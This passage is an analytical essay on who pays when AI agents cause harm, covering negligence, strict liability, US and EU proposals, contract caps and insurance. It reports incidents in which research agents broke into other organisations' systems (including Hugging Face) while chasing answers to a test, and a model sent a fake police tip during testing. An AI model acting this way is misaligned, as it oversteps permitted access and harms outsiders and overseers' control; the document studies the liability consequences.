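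European law leaves more room for argument. Article 11 exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. But a company that builds a product for its own use can be a manufacturer. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU as part of a commercial activity, and a victim could argue that a commercial laboratory puts a model into service when it runs it on its own computers.

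The developer would answer that testing is part of making a product and comes before its first use. That seems the more natural reading for a short safety test, because the directive refers to first use in order to cover products such as lifts and medical devices, which might not be on the market before they start working. The victim's argument is stronger if employees have used the unreleased model for months to write the company's software. Either way, the use must take place in the EU, so a test on American servers probably falls outside the directive even if the victim is in Paris.

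A victim who overcame these obstacles would still have to be an individual, not a company, and have suffered a kind of loss the law covers. Suppose a model escapes from a test in Dublin and deletes private photos from a sharing site. The people who lost photos might have a claim, but the company that runs the site would not. If the laboratory had bought its monitor from another firm, those people could also try suing that firm, because its monitor was on the market even though the model was not. They would have to show that a monitor as safe as people could expect would have stopped the model in time.

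The reasons for treating tests differently from sales are weak when the person harmed is an outsider, who has no more say over a company's tests than over its sales. One reason is that a seller invites customers to rely on its product and can include the cost of accidents in the price, while a laboratory has no customers for an unfinished model. Another is that developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to correct it before release. OpenAI's agents were probably more dangerous than anything it sold because they lacked the safeguards of its public products, yet product liability did not cover them.

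Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. But legal experts told Eastland that those laws may be too weak for rogue agents, and few precedents show who must pay.

The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, maintains that the EU's AI Act already deals with the risks of autonomous agents. Several members of the European Parliament think the 2026 incidents exposed gaps. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy. Uuk said the members worry that people and businesses aren't fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm. Fines under the AI Act may discourage careless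 testing, but they don't compensate the people whose systems a model breaks into.

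## Liability without fault: the proposals for AI incidents

Neither negligence nor product liability is likely to make OpenAI pay for all of Hugging Face's losses. Strict liability would be simpler, because a developer would pay for the harm its agents did to outsiders even if its monitor was as good as anyone could reasonably expect. Several American bills and a long European debate now concern versions of this rule.

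### Why the quality of the monitor might not matter

Outsiders have no way to judge a monitor. Hugging Face couldn't inspect OpenAI's alarms before the attack, and afterwards OpenAI held most of the evidence about them. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says that proving negligence or a defect is an impossible burden when a few laboratories make all the design and safety choices in private. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents did the damage.

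The developer controls how fast its monitor is, because it decides how often to check its agents, how many people to have on call at weekends and whether an unanswered alarm stops a test. If it has to pay for every minute of harm, it must weigh the cost of faster monitoring against the likely losses itself, so a court doesn't need to do so afterwards.

Strict liability also avoids a difficult question about causation. In a negligence case, OpenAI could argue that stopping its test on 27 June would only have delayed the attack. That argument would be irrelevant under strict liability, because the claim would depend on what the agents did, not on whether an earlier decision could have prevented the attack.

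Courts in negligence cases also rarely consider whether a company should have run a risky agent at all. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compares this with a road accident, where the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk it imposed on other people. He expects courts to treat AI the same way. They might examine how OpenAI's staff handled an alert without asking whether the company should have run hacking tests with the usual safeguards removed. A company that must pay for all the harm has a reason to consider whether the risk is worth taking before it starts.

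### Dynamite, tigers and a leaking tank car

Courts already impose strict liability for activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If rubble from a blast hits a passer-by, whoever set it off must pay, however careful they were. Weil thinks courts can and should apply this rule to creating powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands.

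According to Van der Merwe and colleagues, courts deciding whether to apply strict liability to an activity consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care would reduce it, how valuable the activity is and whether it is common. Only a few companies develop frontier models, the most capable AI models, so the activity is uncommon, which supports strict liability. But courts are reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities, and many judges will think AI too useful to qualify.

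A strict liability claim could also fail if reasonable care could have prevented the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a chemical company shipped a toxic liquid in a railway tank car that leaked near Chicago, and the clean-up cost almost $1 million. A federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. An AI developer could similarly argue that a good monitor makes its tests safe enough that negligence law should apply instead. The claimant would reply that even careful companies' monitors miss things. Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent, for example, missed 17% of the overreaching actions in a small test.

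Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that courts typically stop applying the doctrine to a manufacturer once it has sold the dangerous object. The doctrine therefore ends roughly where product liability begins, and could cover a laboratory's tests of a model it hasn't released. But it mainly covers injury and property damage, so Hugging Face would have the same trouble recovering its losses as in a negligence claim.

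### Treating an agent as an employee

The other route starts from the rule that employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if they hired and supervised those employees carefully. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, observes that the law would be clear if a person had broken into other companies as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after the Hugging Face attack, proposes that a company running a model should be liable for the model's actions as if the company had taken them. OpenAI would then be treated as having hacked Hugging Face. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had intended the act.

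Current law doesn't go that far. An employer pays because its employee has committed a legal wrong, which software can't do. Courts or legislatures would have to ask whether the act would have been wrong if a human had done it. That is easy to answer for a break-in but harder when an agent misreads a sales record and issues wrong refunds, because a human clerk could make the same error without being careless. Under the employer analogy, the quality of the company's monitor is irrelevant, but the court may still have to decide whether the agent acted reasonably.

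Employers can also avoid paying when an employee was acting purely for private reasons. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test OpenAI had set them, much as an overzealous employee might cheat to finish an assignment. A developer would have a better excuse if its agent had pursued some strange goal unrelated to its task, even though such an agent may be more dangerous. A law based on this analogy should therefore remove the exception.

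The post proposes extending the rule to criminal liability, which several readers opposed. One agreed that a dog's owner should pay for a bite victim's stitches, but not that the law should treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Another pointed out that prosecutors seldom charge a company over one act by an ordinary employee. Civil liability would probably help victims more anyway, because they would receive compensation.

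### Charging for near misses

When someone stops an agent quickly, the loss may be small even though the danger was large. Under strict liability for the actual loss, the developer would then pay very little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions a small case where OpenAI's Operator agent reportedly spent someone's money without permission. The same safeguard failure might have let it spend much more.

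Weil is mainly concerned with catastrophes that could bankrupt the developer, exceed any insurance policy or leave no working courts. In Weil's example of a near miss, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, but the case would also show that the system would deceive and coerce people. A more capable system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far more harm.

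Weil proposes that developers pay for the harm their systems cause, whether or not they took care. They would also pay punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller harm shows that they had created a risk of an uninsurable catastrophe. Since nobody could collect full compensation after the catastrophe, developers would pay for the risk in advance.

Suppose an agent that a developer is testing breaks into an electricity company's control system. The monitor stops it after ten minutes, and the electricity company spends $200,000 on checks and repairs. In one of every 1,000 such break-ins, the monitor fails and the agent causes a blackout costing $100 billion. The developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion. The table shows what developers would pay over 1,000 break-ins if each had this limit.

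| Rule | For each near miss | For the blackout | Total for 1,000 break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if the developer took reasonable care | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability for actual losses | $200,000 | $10 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Strict liability with punitive damages | $90.3 million | $10 billion | $100.2 billion |
| Actual harm | $200,000 | $100 billion | $100.2 billion |

Under strict liability alone, developers pay about a tenth of the harm. The other $90 billion can't be collected after a blackout, so developers pay it as punitive damages spread over the 999 near misses, at about $90 million each.

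This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, the limit falls to about ten times that loss. Each award in the example would then have to be $9 billion, nearly all the developer could pay, and a $1 trillion catastrophe would far exceed what the damages could cover. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil thinks governments may need to approve models before release, as they do new drugs.

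Punitive damages should also depend on why the loss was small. They should be low if the monitor reliably stops break-ins within ten minutes, since few break-ins would then lead to a blackout, and higher if the developer was lucky. OpenAI intervened on 5 July partly because its agents had overloaded a server, which was closer to luck than to good monitoring.

Courts would need to estimate how often the monitor would fail, and small probabilities are hard to measure. If the chance of a blackout in the example were one in 100, the award would be about $909 million; at one in 10,000, about $9 million. Weil wants safety researchers to develop better ways of assessing such risks, but a jury might have to choose between two experts whose estimates differ a hundredfold.

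Weil's proposal faces two further obstacles in American law. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but the proposal would also have to apply to developers that took care. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is about 450 times the electricity company's loss.

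Courts can consider the harm a defendant might have caused when they set punitive damages. But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) bars juries from using them to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and most victims of a blackout would be outside it. A legislature could change the rule about recklessness, but it couldn't remove the constitutional limits.

### Whether waiting for a catastrophe is enough

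Anthropic took a narrower position in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety. According to Weil, the company told lawmakers that developers should share liability for an actual catastrophe if their safety plans fell short of best practice and this contributed to the harm.

*The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) argues that strict liability should apply to the creators of frontier models. Weil objects that best practice may be inadequate, because researchers don't yet know how to make advanced AI safe. A developer could follow every accepted precaution and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power. It might be better to delay release until safety methods improve. Waiting for a catastrophe before holding a developer liable also fails if nobody is then able to sue or the company can't pay.

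### Unlimited exposure and companies that can't pay

Open-ended liability might discourage useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Weil argues that developers and their customers will keep going while the benefits are clearly greater than the expected harm, and will slow down when the two become similar, which is when society should want them to.

That reply assumes that developers collect most of the benefit. Suppose an AI system has a medical use worth $10 billion to patients, but its developer can earn only $1 billion from it. If the expected harm is $2 billion, strict liability would stop the developer from releasing the system, even though its benefit far exceeds the expected harm. Weil recognises a version of this problem for safety research, which other companies can use without paying for it, and suggests prizes and subsidies.

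A cap on liability would limit how much a developer could owe, as the Price-Anderson Act has done for US nuclear power companies since 1957. Weil thinks a cap makes sense if the main aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes, because a company gains nothing by avoiding losses above the cap. Weil also argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would guarantee the safety of frontier AI.

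Competition with China is the more common objection in Congress. At the September 2026 Senate hearing on rogue agents, most of the subcommittee's Republicans stressed the need to keep up, Roll Call reports. Weil concedes that strict liability might lead developers to move abroad. They would still be liable for harming people in countries with strict rules, but a victim may be unable to collect from a company with no assets in the victim's country. Treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments would help victims collect.

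Other companies have too little money for the threat of damages to deter them. A start-up with $5 million can lose only $5 million, however dangerous its agent is, and a rich developer could put its riskiest work into a small subsidiary. Compulsory insurance is one response. For harms larger than a company can pay for, van der Merwe and colleagues recommend safety rules that apply before anything goes wrong. They would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one.

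Money damages also have little influence on governments. Weil notes that the law generally protects governments from lawsuits, and that officials respond more to political pressure. Strict liability would not help with harms such as election interference either, where no individual has a clear claim.

### Small developers and open models

Strict liability is harder to justify for open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, run it on their own machines and alter it. The original developer can't monitor these copies or switch them off, so it doesn't choose the length of the detection window.

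Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable if someone used even a modified copy to do harm. The no-fault post instead proposes making whoever runs the copy liable. That puts responsibility on the person in control, but that person may have no money to compensate the victim. A reader of the post complained that liability would do little to stop people from running dangerous copies already in circulation.

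The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, with a five-year period of liability for open-weight models. Because the bill covers only frontier companies and catastrophes, small developers would face little risk of liability, but it would probably not help a victim whose losses were as modest as Hugging Face's or Services Australia's.

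### When the deployer created the risk

Developers don't control everything customers do with their agents. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the law hasn't settled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do. Pearson (2026) argues for protecting end users from negligence claims because AI models are too complex and unpredictable for them. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would exempt deployers too.

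It is fair to give that protection to a shop that uses an agent as supplied, but less fair to give it to a company that removes a safeguard. Suppose a delivery firm finds false alarms annoying and turns off its agent's automatic pause. The agent then disrupts a neighbour's booking system for 60 minutes, at a cost of $100 a minute. The pause would have stopped it after ten minutes.

A sensible rule would let the neighbour collect the full $6,000 from the developer without needing to know who had changed the settings. The developer could then recover $5,000 from the delivery firm, but would bear that loss too if the firm couldn't pay. This would encourage developers to make important safeguards harder to turn off, though it may seem harsh.

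### Leaving the question to contracts

Some people would rather let companies decide by contract who pays. A developer and a deployer know more than a court about how quickly each can respond and what a faster response would cost. A bank might pay extra for a guarantee that its agent will stop within five minutes of an alarm, while a small blog might accept an hour. A single liability rule could make the bank and the blog pay for the same level of monitoring.

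The economic argument goes back to Coase (1960), who showed in *The Problem of Social Cost* that people who could bargain without cost would reach an efficient arrangement no matter which of them the law made liable. Coase also stressed that bargaining usually has costs. These costs are prohibitive for outsiders, who cannot negotiate with every company whose agent might break into their systems.

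Contracts can also move losses to the wrong company. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use them to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can do little to test or repair the AI model. Its model bill would void such terms. This ban seems too broad if it also prevents a developer from recovering losses from a deployer that ignored an alarm or removed a safeguard.

It would be better to keep the developer liable to outsiders whatever its contracts say, and to let the companies divide the cost afterwards. A powerful developer might still impose unfair terms on a small deployer, but an outsider's claim would no longer depend on a contract they had never seen.

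### The American bills

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward several liability plans. Some would still require the victim to prove fault.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Would reasonable care be a defence? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Developers | No | Discussion draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Depends on the final wording | Discussion draft |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and users | Yes | Bill, not law |
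| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Frontier developers | No | Model bill for states |

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft CLAIM Act (the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, according to Targeted News Service) on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The bill is the federal proposal closest to the rule Weil wants, though it has no obvious equivalent of the punitive damages for near misses.

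The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The attack on Hugging Face fits that description well, since nobody at OpenAI told the agents to carry it out. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It has one Republican backer. It seems to be the plan that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November in the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

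For victims, the most important detail of the SAFE AI Act may be whether a developer can defend itself by proving that it took care. If it can, victims will again have to argue about the quality of its monitor, instead of having to prove only what the model did and how it harmed them.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy are sponsoring the AI Agent Accountability Act, which grew out of Hawley's plan to punish reckless design and deployment. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would create civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents. According to Stanciuc, the test for developers is whether they put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Victims could therefore be left with the loss if the company had set such limits. At the September hearing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress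 to adopt strict liability instead.

### The White House and existing law

The Trump administration also says it wants AI companies to pay for harm, but it prefers existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. Read literally, that describes strict liability, but existing law is mostly negligence, under which creators often don't pay.

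Existing criminal law may not fill the gap, because the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that nobody might be liable today for an agent's act that would be criminal if a person had done it. The warning is too broad if it includes civil claims, since a careless developer could still be liable for negligence, but it fairly describes what could happen if the developer had taken care.

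At a White House meeting on 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", but a victim can't sue a company for breaking a moral promise. On 9 October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force went further and told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification. The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

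OpenAI's 29 days of silence after it discovered the Medicare access would clearly fail that standard. But Eastland reports that the task force didn't specify the consequences of failing it. Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, which could lead to a prosecution but wouldn't necessarily compensate the victim. A statute that set a deadline for notice and let victims claim for losses caused by a missed deadline would give them more than the current warning does.

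### Europe after the AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a companion to the new product liability law, to make claims over AI easier. Claimants would still have had to prove carelessness, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some circumstances, courts could also have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI's harmful behaviour.

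That presumption could have helped a European victim in Hugging Face's position. Once the victim proved that staff carelessly ignored an alarm, the developer might have had to show that stopping the test earlier would have made no difference. The proposal also covered companies, which can't claim under the product liability directive.

The Future of Life Institute criticised the draft because victims of general-purpose AI would struggle to obtain the evidence to prove fault. It called for strict liability for such systems, arguing that this would account for the difference in knowledge between providers and victims. In 2020, the European Parliament had already asked for strict liability for high-risk AI, with caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage.

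In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft because it saw no prospect of agreement. The incidents of 2026 have renewed the debate. In October, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, spoke with Jahangir about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build and use an AI system. Reviving the old draft would make it easier to prove that a company had responded carelessly to an alarm, but victims would still bear the losses that even a careful company could not have prevented.

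## Contracts, insurance and compensation funds

A liability rule determines whom a victim can sue, but the defendant may not bear the cost in the end. Companies often agree in advance with each other or with an insurer on who will pay for an accident. If neither the companies nor their insurers can pay, the victim's last resort is a compensation fund.

### What developers promise their customers

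The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses limits what a customer can recover to the amount it paid OpenAI in the 12 months before the event. It also rules out claims for lost profits and other indirect losses. Neither limit applies if OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. If OpenAI breaks its promises about security, the customer can claim indirect losses, but the 12-month payment limit still applies. OpenAI accepts no liability for features it labels as beta. The agreement allows OpenAI to suspend a customer's service to end a security emergency but doesn't require it to.

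A newer version of OpenAI's business terms took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms. Its *OpenAI Business Terms* page shows that this version still excluded indirect losses in August. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also describes the 12-month cap as part of OpenAI's standard terms and says that Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. OpenAI's consumer terms, which ConductAtlas reproduces, limit claims to a year's payments or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which apply to shops that supply it with product listings, set the limit at $1,000.

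The agreement also contains indemnities, which are promises to cover what the other party has to pay a third person. OpenAI indemnifies business customers against claims that its services infringe a copyright, patent or similar right, though its *Service Terms* exclude a tool that creates synthetic voices from this promise. CSIS notes that developers' indemnities don't cover injuries, cyberattacks or wrongs an agent commits on its own. In return, the customer indemnifies OpenAI against claims related to any application it builds on OpenAI's models. The customer's promise has no upper limit, because the 12-month cap doesn't apply to indemnities.

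The table uses the example of the caterer who lost $6,000 of food when a building manager's agent cut the power to a freezer. It assumes that the manager built the agent on a developer's model under terms like OpenAI's and pays the developer $100 a month. It also assumes that the caterer wins the full $6,000 and that defending a claim costs the developer $10,000. It leaves out the manager's own legal costs.

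| | Caterer sues the manager | Caterer sues the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Caterer receives | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Manager can recover from the developer | At most $1,200 | $0 |
| Developer can recover from the manager | $0 | $16,000 |
| Final cost to the manager | At least $4,800 | $16,000 |

The caterer gets $6,000 either way, because it never agreed to the cap. The manager does worse when the caterer sues the developer. The manager might avoid part of that bill, since American courts often refuse to apply an indemnity to losses from a company's own negligence unless the contract clearly says so. If the manager has no money, the developer can't collect on the indemnity.

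A liability cap is defensible, because a developer that charges $100 a month can't sensibly insure against every loss its customers might cause, and it usually doesn't know what they use its model for. But the cap depends on what the customer paid, which may have little to do with the risk. Customers also can't easily negotiate a higher cap. CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few developers offer frontier models.

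None of this would have protected OpenAI from Hugging Face, which had not agreed to limit its claims over a break-in. OpenAI was also running its own test, so it had no customer to pass the cost to.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

An accident with conventional software shows how far a contract can reduce a claim. CrowdStrike sells a monitor that watches companies' computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out an update with a faulty file that crashed Windows machines when they loaded it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed.

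Withdrawing the file prevented new crashes but did not restart the machines already down. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Parametrix, a company that monitors and insures cloud services, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. That is about $69 million for each minute the file was available. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because many large companies had high deductibles and low policy limits. These were early model estimates, not totals of actual claims.

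Delta put its loss at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited its liability to an amount in the "single-digit millions", which would be less than 2% of Delta's figure. Delta sued in October 2024 and alleged gross negligence, which in Georgia means a failure to take even slight care. Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the update on a single computer.

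In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court let Delta pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass. She decided only that Delta's allegations, if true, could support those claims. CrowdStrike blames Delta for much of the loss, since other airlines recovered sooner and Delta had turned down offers of help. Even if the cap doesn't apply, a court might therefore reduce Delta's damages for the later days of the disruption.

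OpenAI's business terms have the same exception for gross negligence. A customer who complains that a monitor was 20 minutes too slow is probably alleging ordinary carelessness, so the cap would apply. The exception is more likely to apply if the customer can prove that staff read an alarm and left the agent running overnight.

Air passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so its liability cap did not bind them. But in 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed their suit because federal law on airline services overrode their state-law claims.

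### Waiting periods and deadlines

Companies that can't recover their losses from a supplier may turn to their own insurers. Cyber insurance often covers income lost during an outage, but usually only after a waiting period, commonly 8 to 12 hours.

Suppose an agent disables an online shop that earns $5,000 an hour, and staff restore it 14 hours later. If the shop's insurance policy has a ten-hour waiting period, the shop bears the first $50,000 and the insurer pays the other $20,000. If staff had restored the shop in nine hours, the shop would have borne the whole $45,000. Some policies instead cover losses from the first hour once the waiting period has passed, minus a fixed deductible. With a $10,000 deductible, the shop would bear $10,000 of the loss from an 11-hour outage, but still $45,000 from a nine-hour one.

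Late discovery can also leave a company without insurance cover. Liability policies of this type generally cover only claims made during the policy period. Many crime policies, which insure against theft and fraud, cover only losses that the company discovers before the policy ends or within a short time afterwards, often 60 days.

If a private company had been in Services Australia's position, with a crime policy that covered the incident and expired on 30 June 2026, OpenAI's email would have arrived 12 days too late. The access took place on 19 June, while the policy would have been in force, but the 60 days after it expired would have ended on 29 August. If OpenAI had sent the email on 12 August, when its security team had written up the incident, the company would have had more than two weeks to spare. Renewing a policy usually prevents this problem, but not if the new policy excludes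 AI.

### Insurers add exclusions for AI

Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that such exclusions are spreading through general liability and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders haven't checked for them. A standard form from January 2026 lets insurers exclude injury and property damage arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that have applied to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests.

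The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed wording that excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If the building manager's policy had this exclusion, the caterer could cause the manager to lose coverage for the claim just by mentioning the agent in the lawsuit, and might then win a judgment that nobody could pay.

Cyber insurers have so far been more accommodating. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most are clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions. QBE, for example, still covers conventional cyber incidents caused by AI. However, policies often require a security event such as unauthorised access, and an agent can do damage with access the company gave it. If a company lets an agent into its network to repair weaknesses and the agent exposes customers' data, there may have been no unauthorised access.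 CSIS says security chiefs have also been advised to check how their policies define a "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, the insurer may refuse to pay for what an agent did.

Much of the remaining cover is accidental. Recamara (2026) warns in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in policies that weren't designed for them. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* attributes a figure of over 90% to a July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents. Some people in the industry regard these warnings as marketing for new AI policies, but in a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had suffered losses linked to AI.

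By October 2026, insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars over AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, according to Sina's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. The attack on Hugging Face had prompted insurers and their lawyers to examine whether the insurers would have to pay. Insurance executives also worried about policies that protect company directors, because people might sue the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic over what their models did.

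AI developers themselves have limited insurance. CSIS cites a report from October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

A few insurers sell policies written for AI. AIUC insures companies for up to $50 million if their agents pass an audit against its safety standard, with outside tests every quarter. Armilla covers AI errors and poor performance up to $25 million. Munich Re agrees an error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse, so the customer doesn't have to show that anyone broke into the system. AXA XL's extension covers companies that build or run their own models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT, which leaves out many small businesses.

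### When insurance makes companies safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge risky ones more, make them bear part of each loss and refuse to cover the worst. They can also pay for safety research. Trout works for AIUC, which has an interest in the answer.

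Suppose a developer has $10 million, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage. A better monitor would halve that chance and cost $300,000 a year.

| Arrangement | What the monitor saves the developer each year | Does it buy the monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50,000 | No |
| Full insurance, with a premium that reflects the monitor | $500,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance, with the same premium for everyone | $0 | No |

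Without insurance, the developer can lose only its $10 million, so it ignores most of the damage it might do. Insurance corrects this if the insurer can tell whether the monitor works. Otherwise, insurance gives the developer even less reason to buy the monitor.

Trout expects insurers to help most with rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. Companies tend to underestimate these risks, and competition pushes them to spend less on safety. Insurers help less when a product harms its buyers, because customers can already punish the company by leaving.

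Trout therefore favours a narrow legal requirement that the few major AI developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not meet this requirement through a captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only its own risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives. A captive's money is ultimately the developer's own, and nobody outside the company has a stake in checking the developer's monitors.

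Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS summarises research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and rarely enforced strict security requirements. By reimbursing ransoms, insurers may also have helped to finance more attacks. AIUC is trying to do better by testing quarterly, but it may miss a monitor that someone switches off between tests.

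### Setting premiums from an agent's logs

An insurer could learn more from a record of what an agent does each day. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose pricing insurance for each task based on the customer, the type of task and the log of the agent's actions. The same command to delete a file may be harmless on a test machine but ruinous at a bank.

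Their method scores every action for how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain its result is, how late it comes in the task and how clearly the agent caused it. The score for irreversibility multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data adds nothing. The scores for a whole task give the probability of a claim, *p*. The expected claim is then

*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

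where *v* reflects how clearly the log ties the loss to the agent, *ρ* is the share that the customer keeps, *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible and *C* is the most the insurer will pay. E stands for the average over possible losses. Suppose a task has a 2% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, the deductible is $5,000 and the limit is $30,000. If *v* is 0.9 and the customer keeps 10%, the expected claim is $486. The premium adds a margin for costs and for unusually bad outcomes.

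Xu and colleagues tested the prices on a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks. Charging all customers of a product the same price produced an average error of $17,700 per task, while using the logs and customer details cut it to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. The simulated losses came from the researchers' assumptions because there is no record yet of real claims for AI agents, so an insurer should expect larger errors in practice. Experts accepted 295 of 300 of the method's loss estimates, which suggests that the assumptions are at least reasonable.

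The scores performed worse on real logs. On 5,000 records of coding agents, they ranked a failed task above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network reached 68%, but the researchers preferred their own scores because a customer or claims adjuster can see how they are calculated.

Accurate premiums don't prevent losses by themselves. Xu and colleagues therefore also use the scores to decide when a person should review an action before the agent carries it out. They require a review when it would save more in expected claims than it costs, a rule close to Judge Hand's test for negligence. In 1,000 records of real coding tasks, the rule cut the average of the worst 5% of estimated losses by 72%.

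The method works only for an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, such as one that handles refunds. If an agent might do anything, there is no comparable history to base a price on. The method would therefore exclude the research agents that attacked Hugging Face, whose actions went well outside their assigned test.

### Losses too large to insure

Insurers rely on most of their customers having no accident in any given year. A fault in a widely used AI model could harm thousands of customers at once, as CrowdStrike's update did. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that normally lose $1,000 each a year, but there is a 1% chance that a bad model update costs each of them $100,000. Premiums that match the average loss would bring in $19.9 million a year, but a bad year would cost the insurer $1 billion. Signing up more customers doesn't help, because it raises both figures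 in proportion.

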